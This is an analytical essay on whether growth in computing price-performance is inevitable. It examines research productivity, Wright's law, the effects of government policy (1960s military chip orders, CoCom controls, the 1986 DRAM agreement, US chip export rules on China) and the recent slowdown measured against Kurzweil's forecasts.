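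The target can't explain the early part of Kurzweil's chart. Nobody in the Depression or the Second World War was trying to keep up with a curve, and Moore later recalled that he didn't think anyone was planning a business around his 1975 forecast. A target also has to be achievable. If carmakers had resolved to double fuel economy every two years, they would soon have failed. Chipmakers had a practical way to meet theirs, because making a component 30% smaller in each direction halves its area, so twice as many fit in the same space.

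Chipmakers also needed customers. The cost of a new chip factory has doubled roughly every four years, so firms have had to sell more of each generation of chips to pay for it. In a short recession, a firm that expects its rivals to keep to the schedule has a strong reason to protect its research budget. If sales stayed low for years, firms might not be able to afford the next factory, and all of them could fall behind schedule at once.

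### How much more research the same pace required

The cost of keeping to the schedule has risen steeply. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They were testing a standard assumption in theories of economic growth:

growth rate = α × number of researchers

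The constant α is research productivity, the amount of growth each researcher produces. This equation has the same form as Kurzweil's equation with N, but uses research effort instead of all the resources devoted to computing.

To measure research effort, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then divided the total by the wages of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chip density grew at a steady 35% a year in logarithmic terms, doubling every two years, so research productivity fell 18-fold, or by 6.8% a year. If productivity had stayed constant, density would have been doubling every forty days by 2014.

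The exact figure depends on which research one counts, because firms like IBM and Samsung do a lot of work unrelated to packing transistors more densely. In the 2017 working version, Bloom and colleagues used patents to estimate how much of each firm's spending was relevant, and their industry-wide estimates of the decline ranged from 8-fold to 26-fold. The estimate for Intel alone was 347-fold, but that mostly reflects the company's own growth, since it accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971. A more serious problem is that the data may miss early research by firms that later disappeared, which would exaggerate the increase in research. Bloom and colleagues included several such firms to reduce this error.

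In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a review of this evidence, Clancy argues that a shift in chip research toward other goals, such as saving energy, would have to be implausibly large to explain the decline. For research to be as productive as ever, the share aimed at density would have had to fall from all of it in 1970 to about 5% in 2015. Clancy also notes that the pattern is common but not universal. Research on corn yields shows a similar decline, while cotton and wheat yields improved steadily for long periods with roughly constant research.

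The finding counts against Kurzweil's equation with N, because an 18-fold increase in research effort didn't increase the growth rate. It counts even more against the idea that computing improves by itself. If the industry had employed only as many researchers in 2014 as it did in 1971, then at 2014 productivity transistor density would have doubled every 36 years. Rising transistor density was one of the main reasons computing became cheaper, though it isn't the same as price-performance.

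### Does production itself make things cheaper?

A much older theory says that costs fall because people get better at making things. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, observed that the labour needed to build a given aeroplane in a given plant fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. Wright's law generalises this:

cost = c₀ × Z^(−b)

Z is cumulative production, the number of units made so far, and c₀ is the cost of the first unit. If b is 0.32, each doubling of Z cuts the cost by 20%. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) explains that the usual alternative is a generalised form of Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time, regardless of how much is produced.

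The inevitability argument depends on whether computing costs fall with time or with production. If they fall with production, each lost sale leaves the next machine slightly more expensive than it would have been, whereas a slump in sales does no harm if they fall with time.

The two laws are usually almost impossible to tell apart. When production grows at a steady percentage rate, so does cumulative production, and a graph of cost against one looks just like a graph of cost against the other. Falling costs can also raise production, because people buy more of something when it gets cheaper. Nordhaus showed in 2014 how misleading this can be. In his model, suppose that experience has no effect on costs, which fall by 5% a year anyway. Each 1% fall in price raises sales by 1%, and demand grows by a further 5% a year for other reasons. Production then grows by 10% a year and doubles every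 seven years, during which costs fall by 29%. An economist who looked only at cost and production would wrongly conclude that each doubling of experience cuts costs by 29%.

To get around this, Lafond and colleagues studied American military production in the Second World War, because demand then depended on military needs rather than price and didn't grow steadily. By March 1942, price was no longer among the War Production Board's criteria for placing contracts. Orders rose very quickly, levelled off and then fell, so experience no longer rose steadily with time.

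Ford began making an armoured car in May 1943. Production reached 400 a month by September and had dropped sharply by the following spring, while the labour needed for each car fell throughout. This suggests that costs depended on the total number built so far, since they would have risen when production dropped if they had depended on its current rate. But we can't tell from one vehicle how much of the improvement would have happened with time anyway.

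The researchers therefore compared many products whose production rose and fell at different times. For each they estimated:

change in log cost = −a − b × change in log experience

The term a is the improvement that occurs each month regardless of experience with the product. They ran this on monthly labour records, on early and late costs from a formerly secret munitions handbook, and on indexes of contract prices:

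| Data | Fall in cost per doubling of experience | Share of total fall due to time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost, 523 military products | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, 7 branches of the War Department | 7% | 54% |

Overall, experience and time each explain roughly half of the decline. The evidence is strongest for labour. In the contract prices, the effect of experience is not statistically significant once time is included, and it disappears if each branch has its own time trend. The split also depends on an estimate of how many units manufacturers had made before the war. Other plausible estimates give time a larger share, up to about 70%.

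The study is good evidence that a surge in orders can lower costs, but it is less clear how far this applies to computers. The factories were mostly mass-producing fixed designs, whereas computers became cheaper largely through new designs. Earlier research that Lafond and colleagues review also found rapid progress in some technologies before anyone had sold them, which experience on a production line can't explain. Production may also be partly a proxy for the effort put into improving a product. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* notes that high sales indicate high potential profits, which attract more of that effort. In that case, a collapse in sales would still slow progress, but through smaller research budgets.

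The time trend includes everything that experience with the particular product doesn't explain, such as government research, which grew very fast during the war, and ideas borrowed from other industries. The data had no separate measure of research spending. So it would also be a mistake to treat the trend as independent of the economy. Economists call it "exogenous" because its causes lie outside their equation, and Jurvetson makes a much stronger claim when he uses the same word.

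### What a cut in spending would do

The theories make different predictions about a cut. The research findings need one more assumption, because Bloom and colleagues measured the decline in research productivity without settling its cause. They suggest that progress itself makes the next step harder. A simple equation for this is:

growth rate = α × S × A^(−β)

S is research effort and A is the level of technology reached so far. With effort growing at 6.8% a year and chip density at 35%, β is 6.8/35, or about 0.19, so each doubling of density makes research about 13% less productive. A cut in effort that holds technology back also leaves easier discoveries for later, so progress afterwards is faster than it would have been at that date without the cut.

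The table applies each theory to the same case. Computing normally doubles every two years. Then the money, research or production that drives it falls to half its normal level for five years, before returning to the path it would have followed. For Kurzweil's equation, normal spending is constant. For Wright's law, production normally doubles every year, and each doubling of cumulative production cuts costs by 29%. These two Wright's law numbers are only illustrative.

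| What drives progress | Shortfall after five years | Shortfall twenty years later | If the cut is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time alone | None | None | No loss |
| Spending sets the growth rate (Kurzweil) | 2.4-fold | 2.4-fold | Gap doubles every four years |
| Research, with ideas getting harder | 2.2-fold | 1.2-fold | Delay approaches ten years |
| Cumulative production (Wright) | 1.4-fold | Almost none | Delay of about one year |

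The last two rows give advocates some support. If ideas get harder to find, or if production drives progress, computing can depend heavily on spending and still recover most of the progress it loses in a temporary slump, provided spending returns to its old path rather than resuming its old growth rate from a lower level. In Farmer and Lafond's random walk, by contrast, the losses are permanent, and the evidence doesn't clearly favour either pattern. The Wright row is the least certain. In a mature industry whose production is no longer growing, the loss from a slump would be small at first but would fade slowly.

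The Depression is a poor test of these predictions, partly because calculation was hardly getting cheaper beforehand. Sales of office machines collapsed, but industrial research kept growing. If research drives progress, the slump may have barely slowed it, and a smooth curve through the 1930s would be no surprise. If production drives it, the collapse in sales should have slowed progress somewhat, but too little to detect from so few machines.

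The post-war data are far better, but they include no cut in research spending suitable for testing whether progress depends on it. Research effort on chips rose 18-fold after 1971 despite recessions. Computing's steady growth in those decades is what we would expect if progress needed ever more research and firms kept paying for it, so we can't infer from it what would happen if they stopped.

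## Has government policy ever changed the price or supply of computing?

Government policy has changed the price or supply of computing several times. American military and space orders helped make the first integrated circuits affordable, and in 1987 a trade agreement helped reverse a twenty-year fall in the price of computer memory. Western export controls on the Soviet bloc, shifts in the funding of AI research, and American limits on the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy mainly changed who got computing, and how much. None of these policies aimed to slow computing for everyone. Some effects were large but brief, while others lasted for decades in one country or one field.

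### The first buyers of integrated circuits

When integrated circuits went on sale in the early 1960s, they were slow, and each one cost many times as much as the handful of parts it replaced. The Computer History Museum's *1962* explains that they appealed mainly to the builders of missiles and spacecraft, for whom small size and low power consumption mattered more than price.

Two programmes dominated the early market. Apollo, the American project to land astronauts on the Moon, needed 200,000 circuits from the chipmaker Fairchild for its guidance computers, according to the Computer History Museum's *ICs Rocket to Success*. Around 1965 the Minuteman II, a nuclear missile, overtook Apollo as the largest single customer. The table's figures come from the website History of Computer Communications, which takes them from a book by the economist Richard Nelson. The last column is the difference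 between the first two.

| Year | All shipments ($ million) | To the US government | Government share | To everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 0 |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 94% | 1 |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% | 6 |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% | 22 |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% | 70 |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 43% | 130 |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% | 197 |

*Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965), from the trade magazine Electronics World, put the military share of sales lower, at about 65% of the total in 1964. This figure may leave out sales for Apollo, because NASA is a civilian agency.

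Prices fell quickly. EEJournal reports that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology laboratory designing the Apollo computer bought 100 Fairchild circuits in February 1962 at $43.50 each and another 200 in April at $29.10. A chart in RadioLocman's *No Electronics, No Moon Landing* shows Fairchild's price dropping from $120 in December 1961 to $10 in October 1962. Part of the fall was probably a discount for larger orders. The fall also wasn't uniform across the industry, since Westinghouse still charged the laboratory $77.60 for a similar circuit in March 1963.

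By a rough estimate, an integrated circuit would have cost about 2.1 times as much at the end of 1965 without the government's orders. Manufacturers had by then shipped $140 million of integrated circuits, of which only $29 million had gone to other buyers. Without the government's orders, the industry would therefore have had log₂(140/29) = 2.3 fewer doublings of cumulative output. *Semiconductor Dependency and Strategic Trade Policy* (Flamm, 1993) reports a later rule of thumb for memory chips, that each doubling cuts unit costs by 28%. Applying it here assumes that the other buyers would have bought just as much without the government, that dollars are a fair stand-in for the number of circuits, and that costs depend only on production experience.

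By the end of 1968 the totals were $828 million and $426 million, only one doubling apart, so circuits would have cost about 1.4 times as much. On these assumptions, the effect was large in the mid-1960s and faded as private customers arrived. The effect could have been larger, because fewer private customers would have bought circuits at the higher price, or smaller, because some of the improvement would have come with time anyway.

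Because American firms led the industry, the effect reached the most advanced technology in the world. Flamm describes how American integrated circuits soon made Japanese transistors obsolete, despite their low price.

### Export controls and the Soviet lag

From about 1950 the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. They coordinated the restrictions through CoCom, an informal committee with no power to enforce its decisions. Soviet computing fell far behind during the same decades, but the timing does not by itself show that the controls were the cause.

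The Soviet Union started out close to the West. In 1951 it became the first country in continental Europe with a working stored-program computer, two years after Britain, and it was the third country to put a computer into serial production. It fell behind later. Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, estimates that Soviet factories built perhaps 3,000 of the M-20, an important early computer, and its transistor version over about fifteen years, or about 200 a year. IBM built more than 14,000 of its comparable 1400 series between 1960 and 1963, or about 3,500 a year.

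Goodman explains the gap almost entirely by conditions inside the Soviet Union:

- **Priorities.** The Soviet armed forces knew what their American counterparts were doing with computers and could have demanded better ones, but other things mattered more to them. Soviet engineers also favoured analog machines, which represent numbers as voltages or currents and are poorly suited to keeping records.
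- **Incentives.** Planners judged a computer factory mainly by how many central processors it made. Its managers therefore had little reason to supply good printers and disk drives, or to repair anything after delivery. Replacing a faulty part could take a year.
- **Isolation.** Travel restrictions kept Soviet specialists from meeting Western ones, and political restrictions stopped them from sharing what they learned at home.

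Goodman gives an example of the results: an agricultural institute in Uzbekistan had run an expensive new computer for three years in a room without air conditioning. The computer kept overheating and worked three hours a day, against a norm of fifteen.

The timing is also evidence against the controls being the main cause. An export control reduces a country's supply only if the country wants more than the control allows. In the 1950s and early 1960s, while the gap was opening, the Soviets used less Western technology than they could have, even though they could buy some complete computers, starting with a British one in 1959.

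Demand changed in the late 1960s, when the Soviet Union and its allies decided to copy IBM's System/360, a family of computers that let customers move to a larger model without rewriting their programs. The copies, known as Ryad, went into production in the early 1970s, about eight years after the originals. If price-performance doubles every two years, an eight-year lag amounts to a 16-fold gap in price-performance.

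Controls could have had more effect in this period, but they couldn't stop the copying. IBM had thousands of installations around the world, and Goodman writes that there was no effective way to keep its software or manuals from the Soviet bloc. Even so, the bloc's engineers took about as long to make the copies as IBM had taken to develop the originals. They had to build the hardware with their own factories and components, and it was less reliable than IBM's.

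Other observers gave the controls a larger role, though not the main one. In notes from 1989 in the SAILDART archive, the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote that CoCom's restrictions had important effects on Soviet computing. He suspected that requiring Western firms to get separate licences to maintain and service what they had sold made a difference. He also thought Soviet secrecy did a lot of harm, because the KGB insisted on keeping stolen technology secret and so prevented Soviet engineers from discussing it. *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a study of technology exports, finds a clear case for controls in some fields. But in the fields where the Soviet Union lagged and imported most, it finds that Soviet industry learned little from what it bought, for domestic political and economic reasons.

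None of these writers measures how much of the lag the controls caused. The controls probably added to it, especially after 1970, but Soviet policy mattered more. The Soviet government had excellent engineers, but its own choices left the country with far less computing than it could have had. The effect lasted for decades but stayed within the bloc, because American, Japanese and West European companies kept selling to one another.

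### When memory became dearer

In 1987 the price of computer memory rose almost everywhere. The chips were dynamic random-access memories (DRAMs), which hold the data a computer is working on, and Japanese companies made most of them. After chip prices collapsed in 1985, Texas Instruments and Micron were soon the only American firms still making DRAMs for sale to others. American chipmakers accused the Japanese companies of dumping, or selling below cost. Irwin (1996), in *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict*, attributes only a quarter of the American firms' lost revenue in 1985 to lost market share, and the rest to falling demand.

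Japan signed the Semiconductor Trade Arrangement in September 1986 to avoid punitive tariffs. The US Commerce Department then set a minimum price for each Japanese company every quarter, based on that company's costs up to six months earlier. DRAM costs fall quickly, so a price floor based on old costs tends to be above current costs.

The Japanese trade ministry, MITI, agreed to watch prices in other export markets as well. It had no legal power to make companies cut production, and evasion was common at first. MITI pressed the companies to reduce output in the first half of 1987. That April, President Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods because he thought Japan was not keeping its side of the agreement. Irwin mentions reports that MITI was secretly pleased, because the tariffs showed the companies that they should do as it asked.

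*Measurement of DRAM Prices* (Flamm 1993) describes what followed as the first substantial and sustained rise in memory costs in the industry's recorded history. Between early 1987 and early 1988, the American retail price of a 256-kilobit chip for immediate delivery quadrupled. Large manufacturers, which bought on contract, paid 60% more. About 70% of chips were sold this way, so the smaller increase applied to most sales.

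Both figures understate the change, because buyers expected prices to fall. The long-run cost of making a transistor has declined by 20% to 30% a year, according to *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2018). If chip prices had fallen by 25% that year, a chip that cost $1 in early 1987 would have cost 75 cents in early 1988. The contract price was instead $1.60, 2.1 times as much. Contract prices were therefore more than two and a half years behind the normal decline.

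The increase was nearly worldwide. Japanese firms made 80% to 90% of the DRAMs sold, so a minimum price on their exports was in effect a minimum for the world market. Japan was the exception because the minimum did not apply there. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, concludes that the agreement gave Japanese computer makers an advantage over foreign rivals and harmed American industry more than Japanese industry.

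It is harder to say how much of the increase the agreement caused. From late 1987 to late 1989, US contract prices were well above the official floors, so the floors can't have been holding prices up. In *Semiconductor Dependency and Strategic Trade Policy*, Flamm considers three explanations for the high prices, which could all be partly true. Manufacturers may have underestimated how fast demand would recover, lacked capacity because MITI had discouraged production and investment in 1987, or acted as a cartel.

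American chipmakers favoured the cartel explanation and argued that the cartel had nothing to do with the agreement. Flamm thinks the history contradicts them. In September 1981, when prices were falling, three large Japanese companies announced that they would stop increasing production. Two other companies soon broke ranks, and the attempt failed. Companies did restrain production the following year, after MITI intervened. Before 1986, Japanese companies seem to have limited output successfully only when politicians or officials pushed them to.

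There is better evidence that Japanese companies colluded after the agreement. In 1989, demand was weakening and factories had spare capacity, but the companies cut production and kept prices above the floors. Someone who had attended private meetings of managers told Flamm that each company brought printouts of its rivals' output and capacity. Flamm concludes that the agreement was at least a catalyst for this cooperation. Park (2009), in *An empirical evaluation of the 1986 Semiconductor Trade Arrangement*, estimates that Japanese profit margins on 1-megabit DRAMs were far higher than we would expect if companies had set prices independently to gain production experience. This is consistent with collusion, but it doesn't show how much of it the agreement caused.

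The high prices lasted about three years. They were very profitable for the Japanese companies and encouraged South Korean firms, which the agreement did not cover, to enter the market. Japanese firms' share of world production of 1-megabit DRAMs fell from 99% in 1986 to 60% in 1989, although leading producers usually lose some share as a chip matures. From 1990 American prices for 256-kilobit chips fell below the floors, and those for 1-megabit chips roughly followed them down. In 1988 an international trade panel ruled against the monitoring of exports to other countries, and in 1991 American computer makers got the dumping provisions dropped.

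The effect on computers was much smaller than the effect on memory. Reason's *When the Chips Are Down* reports Flamm's estimate that the agreement added more than $100 to the price of a $600 personal computer. Raising the price from $600 to $700 cuts computing power per dollar by 14%. Nordhaus's regression implies that computing power per dollar was doubling about every eleven months in the late 1980s. At that rate, a 14% loss equals two to three months of progress, which is far too little to notice on Kurzweil's chart.

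### Thirty years at one million instructions per second

Moravec found that individual AI programs kept running at about one million instructions per second (1 MIPS) from 1960 to 1990, because researchers' budgets for each machine fell as computing got cheaper.

Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, reports that after the cuts of the 1970s researchers moved to $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations later in that decade. The workstations cost a thousandth as much as the machines of the mid-1960s, so a thousandfold gain in price-performance would have left researchers with the same power per machine. His figures are round, but by the doubling times he gives, price-performance rose nearly 20,000-fold between 1965 and 1990, which would have given researchers almost twenty times as much power even on the cheaper machines. Inflation explains some of this almost twentyfold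 difference if his prices are not adjusted for it.

Funding cuts only partly explain the stall. Moravec notes that the number of computers in AI research grew greatly, so the field was also dividing its money among more machines. A laboratory with $10 million could buy one large machine in 1965 or a thousand workstations in 1989. If the large machine and each workstation ran at 1 MIPS, the laboratory had a thousand times more computing in total in 1989, but a program on any one workstation had no more than before. The power available to a single program therefore stalled, while AI research as a whole could have had much more computing in 1990 than in 1960.

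Computer chess was the main visible exception. Large companies paid for special chess machines because they brought prestige. Moravec estimates that the chips in Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, did the work of a 3-million-MIPS general-purpose computer. An ordinary personal computer that year ran at a little over 100 MIPS. So engineers could build much more powerful machines for AI when somebody paid for them.

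The stall ended around 1990, when researchers had moved to machines so cheap that spending per machine could hardly fall further. Their computing power then rose from 10 MIPS in 1993 to more than 100 in 1997, doubling about every fourteen months. Moravec has price-performance doubling slightly faster, every year, at the time, so the rise can be explained without any recovery in budgets. Researchers did not regain the computing power they had lost as spending fell in earlier decades. A project that could still have spent $10 million on a computer in 1997 would have had thousands of times as much money for hardware as these projects had.

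This was the longest-lasting of the five effects on the supply of computing, but it was limited to one field and did not change the price of computers. Moravec doesn't give the number of machines or budgets over time, so we can't tell how much of the stall came from government decisions and how much from researchers' preference for having their own machines.

### Chips for China since 2022

The United States began restricting sales of its most advanced computing chips to China in October 2022. Chinese companies use these chips to train AI models and run them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export office, has revised the rules repeatedly since then:

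| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan to license advanced chips worldwide |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the plan |
| 31 May 2026 | Officials confirm that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies also need licences |
| 19 November 2026 | A new rule covers remote access to chips, and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule |
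| 17 February 2027 | Deadline for data centres already serving Chinese companies to get licences |

The 2026 changes addressed two ways around the earlier rules. One was to buy chips through a subsidiary outside China. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have done this without licences for about 18 months, although officials disagreed about whether the law had ever allowed it. The other was to rent chips in somebody else's data centre abroad. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that this let Chinese companies use top Nvidia chips that they couldn't legally buy.

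The November rule requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, rates about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned customers. Officials believe companies have been diverting chips to China through these countries.

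A lot of restricted hardware has reached China despite the controls. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates the amount at more than 1.5 gigawatts of Nvidia chips, measured by the electricity they use, as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is around a million chips. The controls may still have had an effect, because Chinese companies might have bought many more chips without them. We can't measure the shortfall because nobody can observe how many they would have bought.

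By early December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud contracts that companies had delayed or cancelled since the November rule took effect. This is good evidence that the rule changed who gets computing, but not that it reduced the total supply. The data centres can offer the same chips to other customers, and some of the delayed contracts may go ahead under licence. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to do more of their training inside China and to keep using foreign data centres to run the finished models.

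The controls have been in place for four years. They now apply to data centres worldwide, but only to the computing those centres provide to companies from particular countries. There is much less evidence about their effect on prices.

### Did any of these policies slow the frontier?

The 1986 agreement came closest to disrupting the growth of computing. It raised the price of an essential component in almost every country, but it probably delayed personal computers by only a few months. There is no good evidence that any of the other policies slowed progress in the best machines, and the military orders of the 1960s probably sped it up.

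People who think computing is unstoppable can find support in this record. When a policy made computing more expensive or harder to get, buyers and sellers usually found a way around it, and the leading companies kept improving their products. High memory prices attracted new producers from South Korea. Chinese companies that couldn't buy chips rented them or got them through third countries. The Soviet Union fell behind while the rest of the industry carried on without it.

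But none of these governments was trying to slow the advance of computing. The American government bought early circuits because it wanted better missiles and a computer that could fly to the Moon. It restricted exports to keep its own side ahead, which makes sense only if that side keeps advancing. It made the 1986 agreement to rescue American chipmakers, and the agreement lost support at home once computer makers saw how much memory was costing them. Computing kept improving under policies like these, but that is little evidence of what would happen under a policy meant to slow it.

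The case of the early circuits counts against the view that policy makes no difference to the frontier. If government orders made circuits cheaper sooner, then a government decision not to buy them would have slowed computing for some years, without a ban or a treaty.

The memory-chip episode also shows that governments' influence over prices depends heavily on the number of producers. Companies in one country made nearly all the world's DRAMs, so two governments could affect prices almost everywhere within about a year, even though one of them had no legal power to order production cuts. Their influence weakened as other producers entered the market and computer makers organised against the agreement. Some people now propose worldwide limits on advanced chips, but no government has tried one.

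## Can a trend that survived wars still slow down?

It can, and the growth of computing has already slowed. Around 2000, price-performance was doubling every 12 to 18 months. Most measurements since 2005 put the doubling time between two and five years. Heat was the first cause of the slowdown, which began while the world economy was growing.

### Why clock speeds stopped rising

A processor works in steps timed by a clock. For decades chipmakers could keep raising the number of steps per second because they kept making transistors smaller. The power a transistor uses in switching is roughly proportional to:

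capacitance × voltage² × frequency

The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt), the square of its voltage, and how often it switches. If engineers make every dimension 30% smaller, capacitance falls to 0.7 of its old value, they can cut the voltage to 0.7 as well, and the transistor can switch 1.4 times as often. It then uses 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 = 0.48 as much power. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so a chip of the same size can run 40% faster and give off about the same heat. Engineers call this Dennard scaling.

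*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) dates the end of Dennard scaling, in which voltage fell as transistors shrank, to about 2004. Voltage could not keep falling because at very low voltages transistors leak current even when switched off. If the voltage stays the same, the same shrink leaves each transistor using 0.7 (capacitance) × 1 (voltage squared) × 1.4 (frequency) = 0.98 of its former power. A chip with twice as many transistors then gives off about twice the heat. Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 billion steps per second in 2004, and two decades later the fastest desktop chips could reach about 6 billion for short periods.

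Chipmakers responded by putting several processors, or cores, on each chip. Two cores can do two jobs in the time one core takes to do one, but a job that can't be divided runs no faster. Graphics processing units (GPUs) contain thousands of simple processors. They were originally for drawing images, but they also suit the repetitive arithmetic of neural networks.

### How much progress has slowed

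Coyle and Hampton extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022, using standard test programs and the release prices of chips. They report their results as changes in base-10 logarithms, which are easy to mistake for percentages. The table converts these changes to doubling times for price-performance. The GPU figures start in 2006, and their conversion assumes base 10 as well.

| Type of computing | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
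|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processors, many tasks at once | 1.2 years | 2.8 years | 5.9 years |
| Ordinary processors, one task at a time | 2.7 years | 4.8 years | 12.5 years |
| GPUs | – | 2.1 years | 3.7 years |

The first two rows are for whole-number arithmetic. The 12.5-year figure is very uncertain, and the data are compatible with no improvement. On another of their tests, which measures single tasks using decimal numbers, the cost of calculation rose by about 15% a year after 2015. Coyle and Hampton suggest that pandemic shortages and demand from AI contributed to this rise.

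The paper's abstract dates the slowdown to the mid-2010s and no earlier, which is true of raw performance on many tasks at once. But the paper's regressions show that price-performance also slowed after 2005, significantly so on three of the four tests. The tests mostly cover servers, and some of the prices come from retail websites, so the exact rates are less certain than the direction.

Others had noticed the slowdown earlier. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) found that the best GPUs were improving tenfold every 10 to 16 years, compared with every four years over the previous quarter-century. Their doubling time was therefore three to five years instead of 1.2. Grace (2017), who summarised the work, called it a "cursed investigation" because the published prices and speeds conflicted so often. But a separate set of test results showed a similar rate of improvement,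 tenfold every twelve years.

The newest figures show faster growth. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman 2024), written for the research institute Epoch AI, gave a rate that implies doubling every 2.6 years. Epoch AI has since measured the AI chips that customers bought between 2023 and 2025 and found growth of 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), or doubling every 1.7 years.

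This growth was very uneven. Until mid-2024 it was only 6% a year, a rate that would double price-performance every twelve years. Then buyers switched to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips, and price-performance roughly doubled in a year. The average also depends on which chips people buy. Nvidia's H20, which it weakened to comply with American export controls, had only a third of the price-performance of the H100. Google's best chip had nearly six times that of the H100, but Epoch AI uses the manufacturing cost to Google for Google's chips and the price customers pay for Nvidia's.

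MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* estimates the cost of training one large AI model, a job of about 10^26 operations, on the hardware of different years. The cost falls from $12 billion on Titan, the leading supercomputer of 2012, to $105 million on a modern chip in 2026. That is a 114-fold fall in 14 years, which means the cost halved every two years. However, Titan's speed is rated for 64-bit numbers and the modern chip's for 16-bit ones. If a 64-bit operation counts as four 16-bit ones, the fall is about 28-fold and the cost halved every 2.9 years.

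### What happened to Kurzweil's forecast for 2023

In 2005 Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second by about 2023. To check this, we have to decide what counts as a calculation. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses single precision, in which each number takes 32 bits and is accurate to about seven decimal digits. This allows a consistent comparison between old and new chips. Newer chips also do much faster arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which can take only 256 values. That is often precise enough for neural networks, but not for most other software.

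The 2023 figures below come from *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, an online essay, and the comments beneath it. The essay's table mistakenly labels its single-precision speeds as 8-bit. The 2026 figures are the manufacturer's rated speeds divided by $360, the lowest American price that TechSpot (2026) found in July. The last column comes from the double exponential curve that Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century machines.

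| Calculations per second for $1,000 | 32-bit | 8-bit | Kurzweil's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8.0 × 10^13 (AMD RX 7600) | 4.1 × 10^14 (Nvidia RTX 4090) | 1.1 × 10^16 |
| July 2026 | 7.1 × 10^13 (AMD RX 9060 XT) | 5.7 × 10^14 (AMD RX 9060 XT) | 1.1 × 10^17 |

In single precision, $1,000 bought less than a hundredth of the computing power Kurzweil had forecast for 2023, and in 8-bit arithmetic about a twenty-fourth. Nvidia advertises double speed for networks in which half the numbers are zero, but even then the RTX 4090 provides only about a twelfth of the forecast per $1,000. If Kurzweil meant 2005 dollars, a buyer in 2023 had about $1,560 to spend, which closes little of the gap. The comparison otherwise favors him, because it counts the price of the graphics card but not the rest of the computer.

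Kurzweil's own 2024 chart confirms that his forecast was too high. The latest machine on it works out to 1.35 × 10^14 calculations per second for $1,000, about 1/74 of what he had predicted.

By the single-precision measure, computing in 2023 had reached the level that the curve gives for 2016, and it was still at that level in July 2026. A 125-fold shortfall is easy to miss on the chart because it is 2.1 orders of magnitude, a tenth of the 21 that the chart covers.

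### When chips and memory became more expensive

Epoch AI's measurements end in December 2025, before most of the recent price rises. In October 2025 a standard 16-gigabit memory chip cost $8.70 on contract. By September 2026 it cost $48, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. That increase is far larger than the 60% rise in the contract price during the memory shortage of 1987. If the price had fallen at 25% a year, a typical rate for chips, it would have been about $6.70. The actual price was seven times that, so memory is nearly seven years behind its normal price decline.

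AI data centres need more memory than factories can make. In the third quarter of 2026, manufacturers earned 369% more from DRAM than a year earlier, but shipped only about 4% more of it. TechRadar reports that suppliers expect shortages to last into 2028 or beyond.

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while their total capital spending rises by half. Their spending on everything else would then fall by about 9%, from $53 to $48 for every $100 of total capital spending in 2026.

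Graphics cards took longer to rise in price. In July 2026, TechSpot found that their prices in ten countries averaged only 16% above the launch level, because shops were still selling old stock. Three months later, prices had risen a further 35%, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026). If the price of the RX 9060 XT rose by the same proportion, $1,000 would have bought about 5.3 × 10^13 single-precision calculations per second in October, a third less than in 2023. The more powerful RTX 5080 launched at $999 and had reached $2,000, according to Stockton's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000* (2026).

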